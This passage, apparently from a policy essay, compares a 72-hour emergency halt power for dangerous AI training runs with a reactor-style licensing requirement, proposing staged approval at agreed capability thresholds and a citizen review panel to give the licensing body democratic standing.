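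The powers now under discussion in Washington would not amount to a consent requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint would let senior officials halt dangerous development at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under such a rule, work goes ahead unless the government objects in time. A consent requirement would instead prevent a run from starting without a licence, just as a company cannot build a power reactor without a permit.

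A licence for a training run would have to be based on a forecast, because the model would not exist yet. Officials could deal with this by approving the run in stages, with a new decision whenever the model reached a capability agreed in advance. The unions that fought Fermi 1 feared that officials would not refuse a reactor once its owner had paid for it, and officials would face the same pressure halfway through an expensive training run. The pressure should be weaker for training runs, since a developer can save a partly trained model and use its computers for something else while it waits.

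The licensing body would also need a claim to speak for the people at risk. A federal agency answerable to Congress has one, and could strengthen it with a panel of ordinary residents like Cambridge's review board, which spent months hearing evidence. A poll is a poor substitute because people answer in a few minutes without hearing evidence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not say how anyone would measure public buy-in, or in which countries. Congress could agree to a dangerous training run in Texas on behalf of Americans, but people elsewhere would face the same model without a vote.
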